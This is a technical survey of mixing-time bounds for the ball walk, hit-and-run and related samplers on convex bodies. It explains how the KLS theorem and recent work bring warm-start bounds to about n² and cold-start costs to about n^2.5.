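Bad starts can cause slow mixing for reasons other than corners. *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture* (2016) constructs, for every D between 2√n and n/2, an isotropic convex body of diameter D where the local conductance is at least a constant everywhere, but the ball walk still needs about n²D accepted moves from the worst start, up to logarithmic factors. With D = n/2 this is order n³, so no theorem about ψ_n could give n² from every starting point. How to get a warm start, and how much computation that takes, is a separate problem.

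### The layer between two sets

The remaining step is to bound the s-conductance from below. For a set A, one group of points consists of those in A from which the walk is unlikely to leave A in one step, and a second group consists of those outside A from which it is unlikely to enter. The two groups have very different next-step distributions. Points that are close together have similar ones, so a layer of some width must separate the groups. The isoperimetric inequality gives a lower bound on the layer's volume. From points in the layer, the walk crosses between A and its complement fairly often, which limits how hard A can be to leave.

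A point is good if its local conductance is at least 3/4. The local conductance is a log-concave function of the point, because it measures how much two convex sets overlap as one of them slides. The good points therefore form a convex set, K₀.

When two balls of radius δ have centres a distance d apart, the part of one ball outside the other has the same volume as a slab of thickness d through the middle of a ball. A single coordinate of a random point in the ball is typically about δ/√n in size, so the slab holds much of the ball once d reaches δ/√n. At that distance, the balls still share more than half their volume, and about 62% when n is large. At d = δ, in 100 dimensions, they share less than a ten-millionth. Each good point has at most a quarter of its ball outside the body. If two good points are within δ/√n of each other, each also has at most half of its ball outside the other's,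 so at least a quarter of the proposals from either point land in a region of the body that both can reach.

Now let A have mass p, between s and 1/2, and let F again be the flow out of it. Define two groups of good points:

- A₁ contains the good points of A from which the walk leaves A with probability below 1/8.
- A₂ contains the good points outside A from which the walk enters A with probability below 1/8.

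A₁ and A₂ are more than δ/√n apart. Suppose instead that some x in A₁ and y in A₂ were within δ/√n of each other. Then at least a quarter of the proposals from each point would land in their common region. But less than 1/8 land in the part of that region outside A, because the walk rarely leaves A from x, and less than 1/8 land in the part inside A, because the walk rarely enters A from y. These add up to less than a quarter, which is a contradiction.

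The KLS theorem comes in at this point, in the isoperimetric form that Bizeul and colleagues state. Let A₁ grow outwards inside K₀ until it has advanced by δ/√n. At every stage the growing set contains A₁ and misses A₂, so its boundary measure is at least 1/(1.16·ψ_n) times the smaller of the masses of A₁ and A₂. (The 1.16 is there because K₀ is not quite isotropic. If it holds at least three quarters of the body, its variance in any direction is at most 4/3, and the square root of 4/3 is just under 1.16.) Adding up these boundaries over the whole distance gives

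mass of the layer ≥ δ/(1.16·√n·ψ_n) · min{mass of A₁, mass of A₂}.

From a good point in the layer, the walk leaves A with probability at least 1/8 if the point is in A, and enters A with probability at least 1/8 if the point is outside A. Each kind of point has mass at most 8F, so the layer has mass at most 16F.

If F is at least p/32, the conductance of A is already at least 1/32 and there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the points that cross easily take up at most p/4 on either side. Choose δ so small that the points that are not good have total mass at most s/4, which is less than p/4. Then A₁ and A₂ each have mass at least p/2, and the two estimates for the layer combine to

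F/p ≥ δ/(37·√n·ψ_n).

With a step size δ of order 1/√n, the conductance is of order 1/(n·ψ_n). One factor of √n comes from the length of the step and the other from the distance at which two balls stop overlapping. The bound on the mixing time is proportional to the inverse square of the conductance, so it grows as n²·ψ_n².

The bound on rejections implies only that the points that are not good have mass at most 2δ√n, so guaranteeing that this mass is below s/4 requires δ to be at most s/(8√n). The number of steps then grows like 1/s², that is, like (M/ε)². For M = 2 and an error of 0.01, 1/s² is 160,000. This factor would make the bound far worse, though it doesn't affect the power of n.

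Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits avoided this in their 1997 volume paper by analyzing the speedy walk, which is the ball walk without its rejected steps. From x, it moves to a uniformly random point in the part of the δ-ball around x that lies inside the body. The course notes *Lecture 24* explain that the speedy walk's stationary density is proportional to the local conductance, so corners have very little weight. The rejected steps need a separate count. In the speedy walk's equilibrium, the average number of proposals per accepted move is 1 divided by the average local conductance. This number is at most 2 when δ = 1/√n.

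The result, as Jia, Laddha and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing Isotropy and Volume to KLS*, state it, is that the ball walk with step length 1/√n needs

O(n²·ψ² · log^{O(1)}(nM/ε))

steps from an M-warm start, where ψ is the reciprocal Cheeger constant of the body. They measure warmness by chi-squared distance, but a start that is M-warm in the sense of densities has a chi-squared distance of at most M − 1, so their theorem covers it. For a body that is not isotropic, the same theorem gives about n²κ steps if the body contains the unit ball and has variance at most κ in every direction.

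### What each bound on ψ_n gave

Earlier bounds used the diameter D of the body. *Blocking conductance and mixing in random walks* gives a mixing time of order nD²/δ², up to logarithms and not counting idle steps at the boundary. This is the squared ratio of the distance to cover, D, to the distance a step covers in a given direction, δ/√n. An isotropic body has a diameter of at least order √n, so with δ = 1/√n the formula gives n³ at best. The KLS theorem lets us replace D with a constant.

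The table puts the main bounds on ψ_n into n²·ψ_n². It leaves out the other logarithms and sets all unknown constants to 1.

| Date | Bound on ψ_n | Mixing time | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | √n | n³ | 1 billion |
| 2017 | n^(1/4) | n^2.5 | 32 million |
| 2023 | √(log n) | n²·log n | 6.9 million |
| July 2026 | (log n)^(1/4) | n²·√(log n) | 2.6 million |
| October 2026 | constant | n² | 1 million |

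Chen's 2021 bound had already lowered the exponent to 2 in the limit of large n. *Randomized Control in Performance Analysis and Empirical Asset Pricing* (2024), which uses these walks in finance, therefore gave the mixing time as n² up to smaller factors two years before the proof.

The last two rows differ by a factor of √(log n), which the proof removed, but the full theorem still contains unspecified powers of log(nM/ε). So the bound for the ball walk in Õ notation is the same now as it was in September 2026.

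Those other logarithms don't come from ψ_n. One is the ln(√M/ε) in the convergence theorem. The error starts at up to √M and shrinks by a constant factor every 2/φ² steps, so reaching ε takes a logarithmic number of these rounds. This factor grows slowly. Raising M from 2 to 2,000 adds about 3.5 rounds, and so does making the error about 30 times smaller. The rest come from corners and from small sets generally. For example, *Faster polytope rounding* allows for steps as short as about 1/√(n·log(n/ε)), and since the number of steps grows like 1/δ², steps that short add another factor of log(n/ε).

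The logarithmic dependence on M can be relied on only when M is moderate. A start spread evenly over the corner box in the 100-dimensional cube has M of about 10⁴⁵⁴. The natural logarithm of M is only about 1,045, but the walk takes about 10³⁰ steps to make its first move. Volume algorithms avoid this problem because they use starts with small M.

### Why n² is the right answer for this walk

A rough calculation shows why the isotropic cube rules out any bound better than n². If the walk starts at a uniformly random point in the left half of the cube, where the first coordinate is negative, the start is 2-warm. To mix, the walk has to spread the first coordinate over the whole interval from −1.73 to 1.73.

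Each step changes that coordinate by about 1/n, left or right with equal probability. The changes mostly cancel, so after t steps the coordinate has moved by only about √t/n. Moving a distance of 1 therefore takes about n² steps, which is a million when n = 1,000.

A more careful estimate treats the first coordinate as a diffusion between two walls. The excess on the left then fades like a wave whose height falls by a factor of e every 2.4·n² accepted moves. For n = 1,000, δ = 1/√n and an acceptance rate of 79%, the total variation distance takes about 11 million steps to fall from 0.5 to 0.01.

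Longer steps speed up mixing on the cube until δ reaches about 8.7/√n. The walk spreads at a rate proportional to δ² times the acceptance rate, and this product is largest at that δ. The walk then rejects 86% of its proposals but mixes in about 0.9 million steps, roughly 13 times faster. Even with this best δ, the mixing time on the cube is still of order n².

The loss from squaring the conductance also occurs on the cube. The flat cut through the middle has a conductance of about 0.18/n when δ = 1/√n, so the walk crosses it after a few thousand steps at n = 1,000. But a walk that has just crossed is likely to cross back, and spreading through the other half takes millions of steps.

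The constants in the proof are much worse than the exponent. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved a Poincaré constant of 25, which implies ψ_n ≤ 8.9. With that bound, the argument above gives a conductance of at least 1/(329n). For a lazy walk at n = 1,000 with M = 2 and an error of 0.01, the convergence theorem guarantees mixing after about four trillion steps, even with δ = 1/√n and no allowance for corners. The cube needs about 22 million lazy steps at that δ, so the guaranteed time is some 200,000 times longer than necessary on this body.

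The KLS theorem thus settles, up to logarithmic factors, how the ball walk's worst-case mixing time from a warm start grows with the dimension n. The walk itself is unchanged, and improving on n² growth requires a different algorithm.

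## Does hit-and-run now mix as fast as the ball walk?

Yes. From a warm start in an isotropic convex body, hit-and-run also mixes in about n² steps, up to logarithmic factors. Its bounds were weaker for a long time because nobody knew how to use ψ_n to analyze it. A 2022 result first did so, but its bound was enormous in other factors. Two papers in August 2026 removed that excess, and the KLS theorem then turned both of their bounds into n².

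### One step of the walk

Hit-and-run picks a uniformly random direction and takes the line through the current point in that direction. It then moves to a uniformly random point on the chord, the part of the line inside the body. The density for stepping from x to y is proportional to 1/(ℓ·|x − y|^(n−1)), where ℓ is the length of the chord through both points. Swapping x and y leaves this density unchanged, so the uniform distribution is stationary.

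A membership oracle does not give the ends of the chord, so the algorithm has to search for them. It first tests a point on the line at some distance from x. If the point is inside the body, the algorithm doubles the distance until a test fails, and if the point is outside, it halves the distance until a test succeeds. A line leaves a convex body only once in each direction, so this locates the end to within a factor of two. After doing the same on the other side, the algorithm draws uniform points between the two outer limits until one lies in the body. That interval is at most twice as long as the chord, so this takes at most two tries on average, and the accepted point is exactly uniform on the chord. If the body is a polytope given by a list of inequalities, the algorithm can find both ends directly with a short calculation.

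Hit-and-run is attractive partly because users don't have to choose a step length. Chen and Eldan (2022), in *Hit-and-run mixing via localization schemes*, point out that someone who knows only that a body is isotropic must assume the worst case and run the ball walk with step length δ of order 1/√n. Hit-and-run takes longer steps wherever the body has room for them.

In the isotropic cube in 1,000 dimensions, a chord through a random point has an average length of about 0.27. By the same diffusion estimate as for the ball walk, hit-and-run needs about 480,000 steps to reduce the total variation distance from 0.5 to 0.01. The ball walk needs 11 million steps with δ = 1/√n and 0.9 million with the best δ. But each hit-and-run step on this cube takes seven or eight queries, even if the search starts at a sensible distance. That makes about 3.5 million queries in all, which is fewer than the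 ball walk needs with δ = 1/√n but more than it needs with the best δ.

Hit-and-run's other advantage is that it can get out of corners. Suppose the walk is at distance h from each of the n walls that meet at a corner of a cube. The ball walk gets stuck there when h is small. The chords through the point have lengths proportional to h, so a hit-and-run step changes the distances to the walls by a sizeable fraction of h, however small h is. The number of steps hit-and-run needs to leave the corner therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/h.

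### Why the bound stayed at n³

Lovász (1999), in *Hit-and-run mixes fast*, proved the first bound of this kind. If the body contains a ball of radius r and lies inside a ball of radius R, hit-and-run mixes from a 2-warm start in order

n²·(R/r)²·ε⁻²·log(2/ε)

steps. After preprocessing that makes R/r about √n, this is n³ for a fixed error.

A long cylinder of length 2R, whose cross-section is a ball of radius 1, shows that the dependence on n, R and r is the best possible. Most of its points are so close to the curved wall that a typical chord has length of order 1/√n. Only about 1/√n of that length runs along the axis, so each step moves the walk about 1/n in either direction. Covering a distance R therefore takes about n²R² steps.

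In *Hit-and-Run from a Corner*, Lovász and Vempala (2005) reduced the dependence on the starting distribution and the error to log(M/ε). They also showed that the walk mixes rapidly from any interior point, which no earlier walk was known to do. In separate work, they replaced R by the typical distance of a point from the centre of gravity. In an isotropic body that distance is √n and r is at least 1, which gives a bound of n³·log³(M/ε).

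The cylinder does not rule out a better bound for isotropic bodies, because a long cylinder isn't isotropic. The KLS approach exploits this difference for the ball walk. But in 2013, according to *A Cubic Algorithm for Computing Gaussian Volume*, there was still no known analogue of the KLS conjecture that would imply faster mixing for hit-and-run.

The obstacle was in how the proofs measured distance. Near the surface, a tiny movement can change the available chords completely, so ordinary distance is a poor guide to whether two points have similar next steps. Lovász used the cross-ratio distance instead. If the line through x and y meets the surface at p and q, in the order p, x, y, q, this distance is

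|x − y|·|p − q| / (|x − p|·|y − q|),

which grows without limit as either point approaches the surface. The isoperimetric inequality for this distance was already the best possible, so there was nothing left to improve in it.

Zhang traces a second loss to the localization lemma. The lemma reduces a bad cut of the body to a bad cut of one line segment, but the proof cannot control which segment. Lovász and Vempala therefore had to allow for the longest relevant chord, of length D, and got a conductance of order 1/(nD). Their refinement reduces the effective D to √n in isotropic position, so the conductance is n^(−3/2) and its inverse square is n³.

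### The first n², and its price

Chen and Eldan were the first to get ψ_n into a bound for hit-and-run. From an M-warm start in an isotropic body, they proved a mixing time of order

n²·ψ_n²·(M/ε)¹¹·log⁵(M/ε),

provided that n is at least a constant times log(M/ε).

The proof runs stochastic localization until its narrowing Gaussian factor has variance 1/n in every direction. The resulting distribution is concentrated in a region of radius about 1, usually well inside the body, where the surface hardly affects a step. The flow across any cut can only decrease on average during the process, so a lower bound on the flow at the end also applies to the original walk.

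The exponent 11 arises because the argument has to work for small sets, down to mass s = ε/(2M). It first discards a layer near the surface, where the walk has less room than some common radius. This layer must be negligible even compared with s, so the radius must shrink like s², and the conductance bound contains the square of the radius, s⁴. The process must also leave a fair amount of mass on both sides of the cut, and the bound on the probability of this contributes another factor of s^1.5. The conductance bound is therefore proportional to s^5.5, and squaring it gives the exponent 11.

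For M = 2 and an error of 0.01, the factor (M/ε)¹¹·log⁵(M/ε) is about 10²⁹. With all unknown constants set to 1, this bound improves on n³·log³(M/ε) only when n exceeds about 6·10²⁶. The bound mattered because it showed that n² was the right target. Chen and Eldan asked whether the dependence on M could be made polylogarithmic.

A much easier argument reduces the exponent. Daniel Rudolf and Mario Ullrich proved that hit-and-run has at least half the s-conductance of the ball walk with any step length δ. Zhang observes that the simple ball-walk argument with short steps therefore also works for hit-and-run and gives (M/ε)², up to a logarithmic factor. The better ball-walk bound doesn't carry over, because its proof uses the speedy walk, which has a different stationary distribution.

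### Zhang's proof

Ruizhe Zhang's theorem of August 2026 answers the question. From an M-warm start in an isotropic convex body, hit-and-run mixes in

O(n²·ψ_n²·log³(M/ε))

steps. (Zhang, like Chen and Eldan, uses ψ_n for the smallest Cheeger constant, so the formula in the paper has ψ_n⁻² in place of ψ_n².) The best bound on ψ_n at the time was Letwin's, which left a factor of √(log n). Lörler and Oberdörster (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Hit-and-Run Beyond Log-Concavity via Variational Hypocoercivity*, insert the KLS theorem and get

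O(n²·log³(M/ε)).

At n = 1,000 the factor that disappears is 2.6.

The proof follows the outline of the ball-walk argument. It uses a layer between the points from which the walk rarely leaves a set A and those from which it rarely enters A. Unlike in the ball walk, the length of a typical step depends on the position. Zhang measures this length by r(x), the largest radius at which the ball around x has at least 63/64 of its volume inside the body. A hit-and-run step from x covers at least r(x)/32 with probability at least 7/8. The radius r(x) falls to zero at the surface, and its average over an isotropic body is at least of order 1/√n.

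Distances are then measured in units of this scale, so a short movement of length d near x counts as d/r(x). Two points closer than a constant divided by √n in these units have overlapping next-step distributions, and the layer must be at least that wide. In ordinary units the layer is thin wherever r is small, so bounding its mass requires a lower bound on the boundary of A that weights each piece in proportion to r. The KLS inequality weights all boundary equally and doesn't give this bound directly, because it allows most of the boundary to lie near the surface, where it would have little weight.

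To rule this out, Zhang uses a 2017 theorem of Klartag to split the body into line segments. The theorem treats A as having a surplus of mass and the rest of the body as having a deficit, and moves the surplus to fill the deficit with the least total transport distance. The best plan moves everything along straight segments, and the surplus on each segment exactly fills the deficit on that segment. So if A holds a fraction p of the body's mass, it also holds a fraction p of the mass on every segment. For example, if A is the left half of an isotropic cube, the segments run straight from the left face to the right face, and half of each lies in A.

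Every segment therefore crosses the boundary of A. On a single segment, the weighted boundary is at least a constant times

(m/σ) · p/(1 + log(1/p)),

where m is the average of r on the segment and σ is the standard deviation of position along it. It remains to show that m/σ is not too small on average. The average of m over all segments is the average of r over the body, which is at least of order 1/√n.

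The Poincaré constant C_P enters only in the bound on σ. The transport plan comes with a function u that increases at rate 1 along every segment and is 1-Lipschitz on the whole body. On each segment, σ² is the variance of u. The average of these variances is at most the variance of u over the whole body, which is at most C_P because the gradient of u has length at most 1. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved that C_P is at most 25, so the root-mean-square value of σ is at most 5 in every dimension. Single segments can be far longer, as in an isotropic simplex, whose edges have length about 1.4n. But nearly all the simplex's mass is elsewhere, so such segments have little effect on the average.

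The segments with the most room might also have the largest σ, so we need to show that a few segments cannot account for nearly all the room. This follows because the scale r is a concave function, and the average square of such a function is at most twice the square of its average. The average of m/σ is therefore at least of order 1/(√n·ψ_n). Multiplying by the width of the layer gives a conductance of order 1/(n·ψ_n·log(M/ε)). Squaring the conductance gives two of the three logarithms in the theorem, and the third comes from the convergence theorem.

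Zhang credits GPT-5.6 Sol Pro with finding the approach that uses Klartag's theorem, after several conversations about whether localization could improve on Chen and Eldan's result.

### A shorter proof with a better bound

Soon after Zhang's first version appeared, Kook and Vempala (2026), in *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run*, independently proved a stronger bound for uniform distributions without using conductance. They bound the spectral gap λ, which controls convergence directly: each step multiplies the chi-squared distance from the target by at most (1 − λ)². For any convex body that contains a ball of radius r, isotropic or not, they show that

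λ ≥ c·r²/(n²·C_P),

with c universal. For r = 1, the walk therefore needs O(n²·C_P·log(M/ε)) steps, where M and ε are now the chi-squared distances at the start and the end.

Their statement in terms of the covariance has an extra factor of log n, which comes from Klartag's 2023 bound on C_P. The KLS theorem removes this factor, which is 6.9 at n = 1,000. The number of steps is then of order n² times the largest variance in any direction, times log(M/ε).

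The gap also depends on the radius r. An isotropic ball has radius √(n + 2) and a bounded Poincaré constant, so the gap is of order 1/n and hit-and-run mixes in about n steps. A ball walk with δ = 1/√n takes about n² steps to mix on the same ball.

The proof shows that any function f with average zero must vary noticeably along chords. If f were constant on almost every chord, a hit-and-run step would leave it unchanged and the walk would never mix. Kook and Vempala look for a vector field v that vanishes on the surface and has divergence f. The component of v along a given chord is zero at both ends, so its derivative along the chord averages to zero. Averaging these derivatives over all directions at one point and multiplying by the dimension n gives the divergence, which is f. So f is n times an average of functions, one for each direction, that have mean zero on every chord in that direction.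 Each of these functions is orthogonal to any function that is constant on those chords, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a lower bound on how much f varies along chords. The bound is good if v has a small gradient.

The Babuška–Aziz constant, from the theory of partial differential equations, describes how small the gradient can be. For convex bodies, known results bound it by a modified Poincaré constant that gives less weight to gradients near the surface by multiplying the squared gradient at each point by the squared distance to the surface. Kook and Vempala show that this modified constant is at most of order n²·C_P/r². They shrink the body by a factor of 1 − 1/(2n), which keeps about 61% of the volume and leaves every remaining point at least r/(2n) from the surface. The n² in the bound comes from squaring this distance.

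They report that GPT 5.6 Pro suggested a preliminary version of the main argument.

The table compares the bounds for an isotropic body, with all constants, including ψ_n and C_P, set to 1. A 2-warm start has a chi-squared distance of at most 1, and a final chi-squared distance of 0.0004 guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.01.

| Proved by | Bound | At n = 1,000, M = 2, error 0.01 |
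|---|---|---|
| Lovász and Vempala | n³·log³(M/ε) | 150 billion |
| Chen and Eldan | n²·ψ_n²·(M/ε)¹¹·log⁵(M/ε) | 10³⁵ |
| Zhang | n²·ψ_n²·log³(M/ε) | 150 million |
| Kook and Vempala | n²·C_P·log(M/ε) | 8 million |

The gap between the last two rows widens for poor starts. In the tiny corner box of the 100-dimensional cube, M is about 10⁴⁵⁴ and the ball walk takes about 10³⁰ steps to make its first move. For hit-and-run from the same start, Zhang's formula gives about 10 trillion steps and Kook and Vempala's gives about 10 million. Kook and Vempala note that the ball walk cannot avoid a linear dependence on M, so hit-and-run is now provably better in this respect.

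Neither theorem covers a cold start, because a single point also has infinite chi-squared distance from the uniform distribution.

### Moving along one coordinate at a time

Coordinate hit-and-run picks one of the n coordinate axes at random instead of an arbitrary direction, then moves to a uniformly random point on the chord parallel to that axis. It is a form of Gibbs sampling, and it is popular because each step takes little computation. For a polytope with m inequalities, finding the chord in a general direction takes about mn multiplications. Along an axis, only one coordinate changes, so about m operations are enough if the program tracks the slack in each inequality.

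Its theory developed later. Whether it mixes in polynomial time at all was an open question until Narayanan and Srivastava (2020), in *On the mixing time of coordinate Hit-and-Run*, proved a polynomial bound from a warm start. Kook and Vempala's method works here almost without change and gives

O(n³·C_P·log(M/ε))

steps for a body that contains a unit ball. The additional factor of n appears because the walk can use only n directions, so the proof loses the benefit of averaging over all of them. They mention a conjecture that this bound is the best possible. With the KLS theorem, it becomes n³·log(M/ε) for isotropic bodies. On a polytope, the bounds for the two versions then imply about the same amount of arithmetic, because n times as many steps each cost about 1/n as much.

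The coordinate version can be far faster than this on particular bodies. In a cube aligned with the axes, each step replaces one coordinate with a fresh random value, so the position is exactly uniform once the walk has picked every coordinate at least once. At n = 1,000, this takes about 7,500 steps on average. The advantage depends on the cube's orientation, which doesn't affect ordinary hit-and-run.

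The standard simplex, where all coordinates are non-negative and add up to at most 1, is another fast case. *A Tale of Two Walks* (2026) gives a mixing time of O(n·(log n + log(1/ε))) for it. The proof adds an extra coordinate equal to 1 minus the sum of the others. Each step then pools this coordinate with a randomly chosen one and splits the total between them uniformly at random. Physicists study the same process as a model of energy exchange, and its spectral gap here is exactly 1/(2n). Kook and Vempala's general bound gives order n³ for the simplex, apart from the logarithm, because the squared radius of the largest ball inside it and its Poincaré constant both shrink like 1/n².

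### Densities that are not uniform

Some volume algorithms pass through a series of distributions on the body, each with density proportional to e^(−b·x) for a fixed vector b. These densities are called log-affine because their logarithms are linear functions. Hit-and-run can sample from them by using a simple formula to draw each point from an exponential distribution cut off at the ends of the chord.

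Zhang extends the theorem to this case. If the variance in every direction lies between 1/C₀ and C₀, the mixing time from an M-warm start is

O(C₀²·n²·ψ_n²·log³(M/ε)),

and the KLS theorem again removes ψ_n². The local scale now has to be small wherever the density changes quickly, as well as near the surface. The old proof that nearby points have similar next steps works only for uniform chords. Zhang therefore analyzes an auxiliary walk that makes short moves at randomly chosen scales, and shows that hit-and-run crosses every cut at least as easily up to a constant factor. Kook and Vempala's theorem covers only uniform distributions, so it does not replace this result.

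Lörler and Oberdörster study smooth densities on the whole space, where there is no boundary to shorten the chords. They assume that the density e^(−V) is isotropic and log-concave, that the second derivative of V in every direction is at most L, and that V satisfies a mild growth condition. Their theorem then gives a spectral gap of order at least 1/(n·L·C_P). The KLS theorem bounds C_P by a constant, so the gap is of order at least 1/(n·L) and the walk needs about n·L steps from a warm start. For a standard Gaussian, L is 1 and the bound is about n steps, compared with n² for the worst convex bodies.

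Their result also applies to some distributions that are far from log-concave, such as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ in one direction and 1 in all others, bent into a semicircle. The bent Gaussian's gap is at least of order 1/(σ²·n), the same bound as for the unbent one. The KLS theorem does not apply to the bent version, so they derive its Poincaré constant from that of the original Gaussian, which works because bending stretches distances by at most a constant factor.

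## What does it cost to start from a single known point?

Starting from a single known point, the fastest proven algorithm takes about n^2.5 queries to draw one random point from a near-isotropic convex body. The n² bounds for the ball walk and hit-and-run apply only from a warm start. The KLS theorem does not remove this difference, because it gives a Poincaré inequality and handling a bad start requires a stronger inequality.

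An algorithm needs these extra queries only to get its first good random point. It can then keep walking from there, and each further point takes about n² queries. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the first point in 1,000 dimensions takes as many queries as the next 32 combined.

### How bad a cold start is

If the body contains a known unit ball, an algorithm can easily draw a uniformly random starting point from that ball. This start is M-warm, where M is the volume of the body divided by the volume of the ball. For the isotropic cube, M is about 4·10⁹³ in 100 dimensions and 10¹⁴²⁵ in 1,000.

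The best bounds for hit-and-run depend on M only through log M, but log M is large for this start. It is 215 at n = 100 and 3,281 at n = 1,000, so it grows slightly faster than n. The August 2026 bound of n²·C_P·log M therefore becomes roughly n³.

Walks that reject proposals can also get stuck in corners, and guarantees that depend only on M must allow for this even when the walk starts in the middle.

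### In-and-Out

Kook, Vempala and Zhang (2024), in *In-and-Out*, introduced a walk for which we can count the moves and the failed proposals separately. Each step from a point x has two parts:

1. Draw y from a Gaussian centred at x with variance h in every coordinate, and accept it even if it lies outside the body.
2. Draw proposals from a Gaussian centred at y with the same variance until one lies in the body, and move there.

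If the second part takes more than a preset number of proposals, the algorithm gives up and starts again.

The uniform distribution is exactly stationary for this walk, apart from a small bias due to the limit on proposals. The analysis doesn't require a conductance bound. The chi-squared distance from the uniform distribution shrinks by a factor of at least 1 + h/C_P per step, so the number of steps needed is proportional to C_P/h.

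How large h can be depends on how many proposals the walk needs. Let ℓ(y) be the probability that a proposal from y lands in the body. In equilibrium, y has density ℓ(y) divided by the volume of the body, and the walk needs 1/ℓ(y) proposals on average from a given y. When we multiply these and integrate over y, ℓ(y) cancels, so the overall average number of proposals is the volume of the region where y can fall divided by the volume of the body.

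That region extends a few multiples of √h beyond the surface. If a body contains the unit ball, extending it by a distance t in every direction multiplies its volume by at most (1 + t)ⁿ, which is less than e for t = 1/n. So √h should be about 1/n, and h about 1/n². Points y farther out are rare, and the limit on proposals deals with them. An M-warm start can raise the average by at most a factor of M.

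Kook and colleagues prove that the walk needs about n²·Λ steps, up to powers of log M and other logarithms, where Λ is the body's largest variance in any direction. Their bound on queries is about M·n²·Λ. From a warm start, the two bounds agree up to logarithms. From a corner of the 100-dimensional cube, the walk would typically need about e¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³ proposals to complete its first step.

Their proof used a bound on C_P of order Λ·log n, and the KLS theorem removes the logarithm. With the explicit bound of 25, In-and-Out needs at most about 4 billion steps for an isotropic body with n = 1,000, M = 2 and a total error of 0.01, compared with the 4 trillion that the conductance argument guarantees for the ball walk. This does not give an explicit number of queries, because the constant in the bound on proposals per step is still unspecified.

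For stretched bodies, a newer method from Liu and colleagues is faster from a warm start. It simulates a particle that moves in straight lines and reflects off the surface, which replaces Λ with √Λ.

### Why the KLS theorem does not shorten a cold start

The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average squared density ratio between the starting distribution and the target. For a start spread evenly over part of the body, it equals log M. Kook and colleagues show how it falls under two different inequalities:

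- A Poincaré inequality makes it fall by a fixed amount per step, about h/(2·C_P), until it reaches 1.
- A log-Sobolev inequality makes it fall by a fixed proportion per step, about h/(2·C_LSI), where C_LSI is the constant in that inequality.

When the walk starts from the unit ball in the 1,000-dimensional cube, the initial divergence is 3,281. Reducing it to 1 takes about 6,560·C_P/h steps using the Poincaré constant C_P, or about 16·C_LSI/h steps using the log-Sobolev constant C_LSI. The coefficient 6,560 is proportional to log M, and the coefficient 16 is proportional to log log M.

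The log-Sobolev inequality has the same right-hand side as the Poincaré inequality, up to a factor of 2, but puts an entropy in place of the variance:

E[f² log f²] − E f² · log E f² ≤ 2·C_LSI · E|∇f|².

If this held for all isotropic log-concave distributions with one universal C_LSI, a single point would cost barely more than a warm start. The one-sided exponential distribution rules this out. For f(y) = e^(sy), the function that showed that the Poincaré constant is at least 4, the inequality requires C_LSI to be at least

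(2/a²) · (a/(1 − a) + ln(1 − a)), with a = 2s.

This is 17 at s = 0.45 and 990 at s = 0.499, and it grows without bound as s approaches 1/2. No improvement in the Poincaré constant could prevent this growth.

A diffusion on a line can take a long time to return from a distant start. The Langevin diffusion for the exponential distribution drifts back towards the bulk at constant speed, so it takes time T to return from distance T, where log M is about T. For a Gaussian, the drift is proportional to the distance, and the return takes time of order log T.

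A convex body has a finite diameter D, which limits how far out the walk can start. Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan asked in 1997 how the log-Sobolev constant, C_LSI, depends on D. In *Stochastic Localization + Stieltjes Barrier = Tight Bound for Log-Sobolev* (2017), Lee and Vempala showed that C_LSI is at most of order D for isotropic log-concave distributions, improving the previous bound of D². The ball walk therefore needs about n²·D accepted moves from any starting point that is not extremely close to the surface. Cutting the body off at a distance of order √n from its centre removes a negligible part of the volume, so D can be of order √n and the bound becomes n^2.5.

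*Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Conjecture* constructs a body on which the ball walk cannot beat this bound, again because of the exponential distribution. The body is a cone of height n, with its tip cut off so that the diameter is D. The share of the cone's volume more than y from the base is (1 − y/n)ⁿ, or about e^(−y), so position along the axis is almost exponentially distributed. A ball walk near the cut end moves about 1/n along the axis per step, almost equally often in each direction. Near the slanted walls it rejects slightly more moves towards the tip, so it drifts towards the base by about 1/n² per step on average. At that rate, covering a distance D takes about n²·D steps.

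These results bound the number of accepted moves. In-and-Out also needs only about n^2.5 steps from any point of an isotropic body, but there is no limit on the number of proposals per step when the start is bad. For years, n^2.5 was a bound for an idealized walk in which every query produced a move.

### A chain of warm starts

An actual algorithm can avoid bad starts by moving through a chain of distributions, each a warm start for the next. The volume algorithm of 1989 did this with growing pieces of the body. Gaussian cooling, which Cousins and Vempala introduced in 2015, uses Gaussians restricted to the body instead. With the known point at the origin, the distribution at each stage has density proportional to

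exp(−|x|²/(2σ²)) inside the body.

At σ² = 1/n, a random point from the full Gaussian lies in the unit ball about half the time, so the algorithm can draw its first point by rejection sampling. It then raises σ² until the Gaussian factor has little effect on the distribution.

*Thin-Shell Stability of Gaussian Cooling* (Kook and Vempala, 2026) recounts how the query bounds for cold starts fell. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and sets constants to 1.

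| Date | Work | Queries | At n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits | n⁵ | 10¹⁵ |
| 2006 | Lovász and Vempala | n⁴ | 10¹² |
| 2015 | Cousins and Vempala | n³ | 1 billion |
| 2025 | Kook and Vempala | n^2.75 | 178 million |
| 2026 | Kook and Vempala | n^2.5 | 32 million |

The last three bounds require a body that is already fairly round.

Each stage of a chain has to produce a warm start for the next, and closeness in total variation does not guarantee this. A distribution within 0.01 of its target can still have 1% of its mass in a tiny region, where its density is far higher than the target's. In-and-Out's guarantee is in Rényi divergence, which is large when the density ratio is large on even a small set. *Faster Logconcave Sampling from a Cold Start in High Dimension* (Kook and Vempala, 2025) showed that a start that is warm in such an averaged sense is enough,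 and used this to get below n³ for the first time. *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (Kook and Vempala, 2025) simplified the argument by controlling the same divergence along the whole chain.

The number of stages depends on how much the squared distance |X|² from the known point varies. If |X|² has variance W at a given stage, raising σ² by a factor of 1 + α moves its average by about α·W/(2σ²). For the distributions before and after the increase to overlap well, this shift should be no larger than √W, the typical spread of |X|², so α should be about σ²/√W.

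Doubling σ² therefore takes about √W/σ² stages. Each stage takes about n²·σ² queries, because the Gaussian factor alone keeps the Poincaré constant below σ². Each doubling therefore takes about n²·√W queries, whatever the value of σ². The chain can end once σ² reaches about √W. If W is of order n, reaching that point takes about 15 doublings at n = 1,000, and the total is n^2.5 queries up to logarithmic factors.

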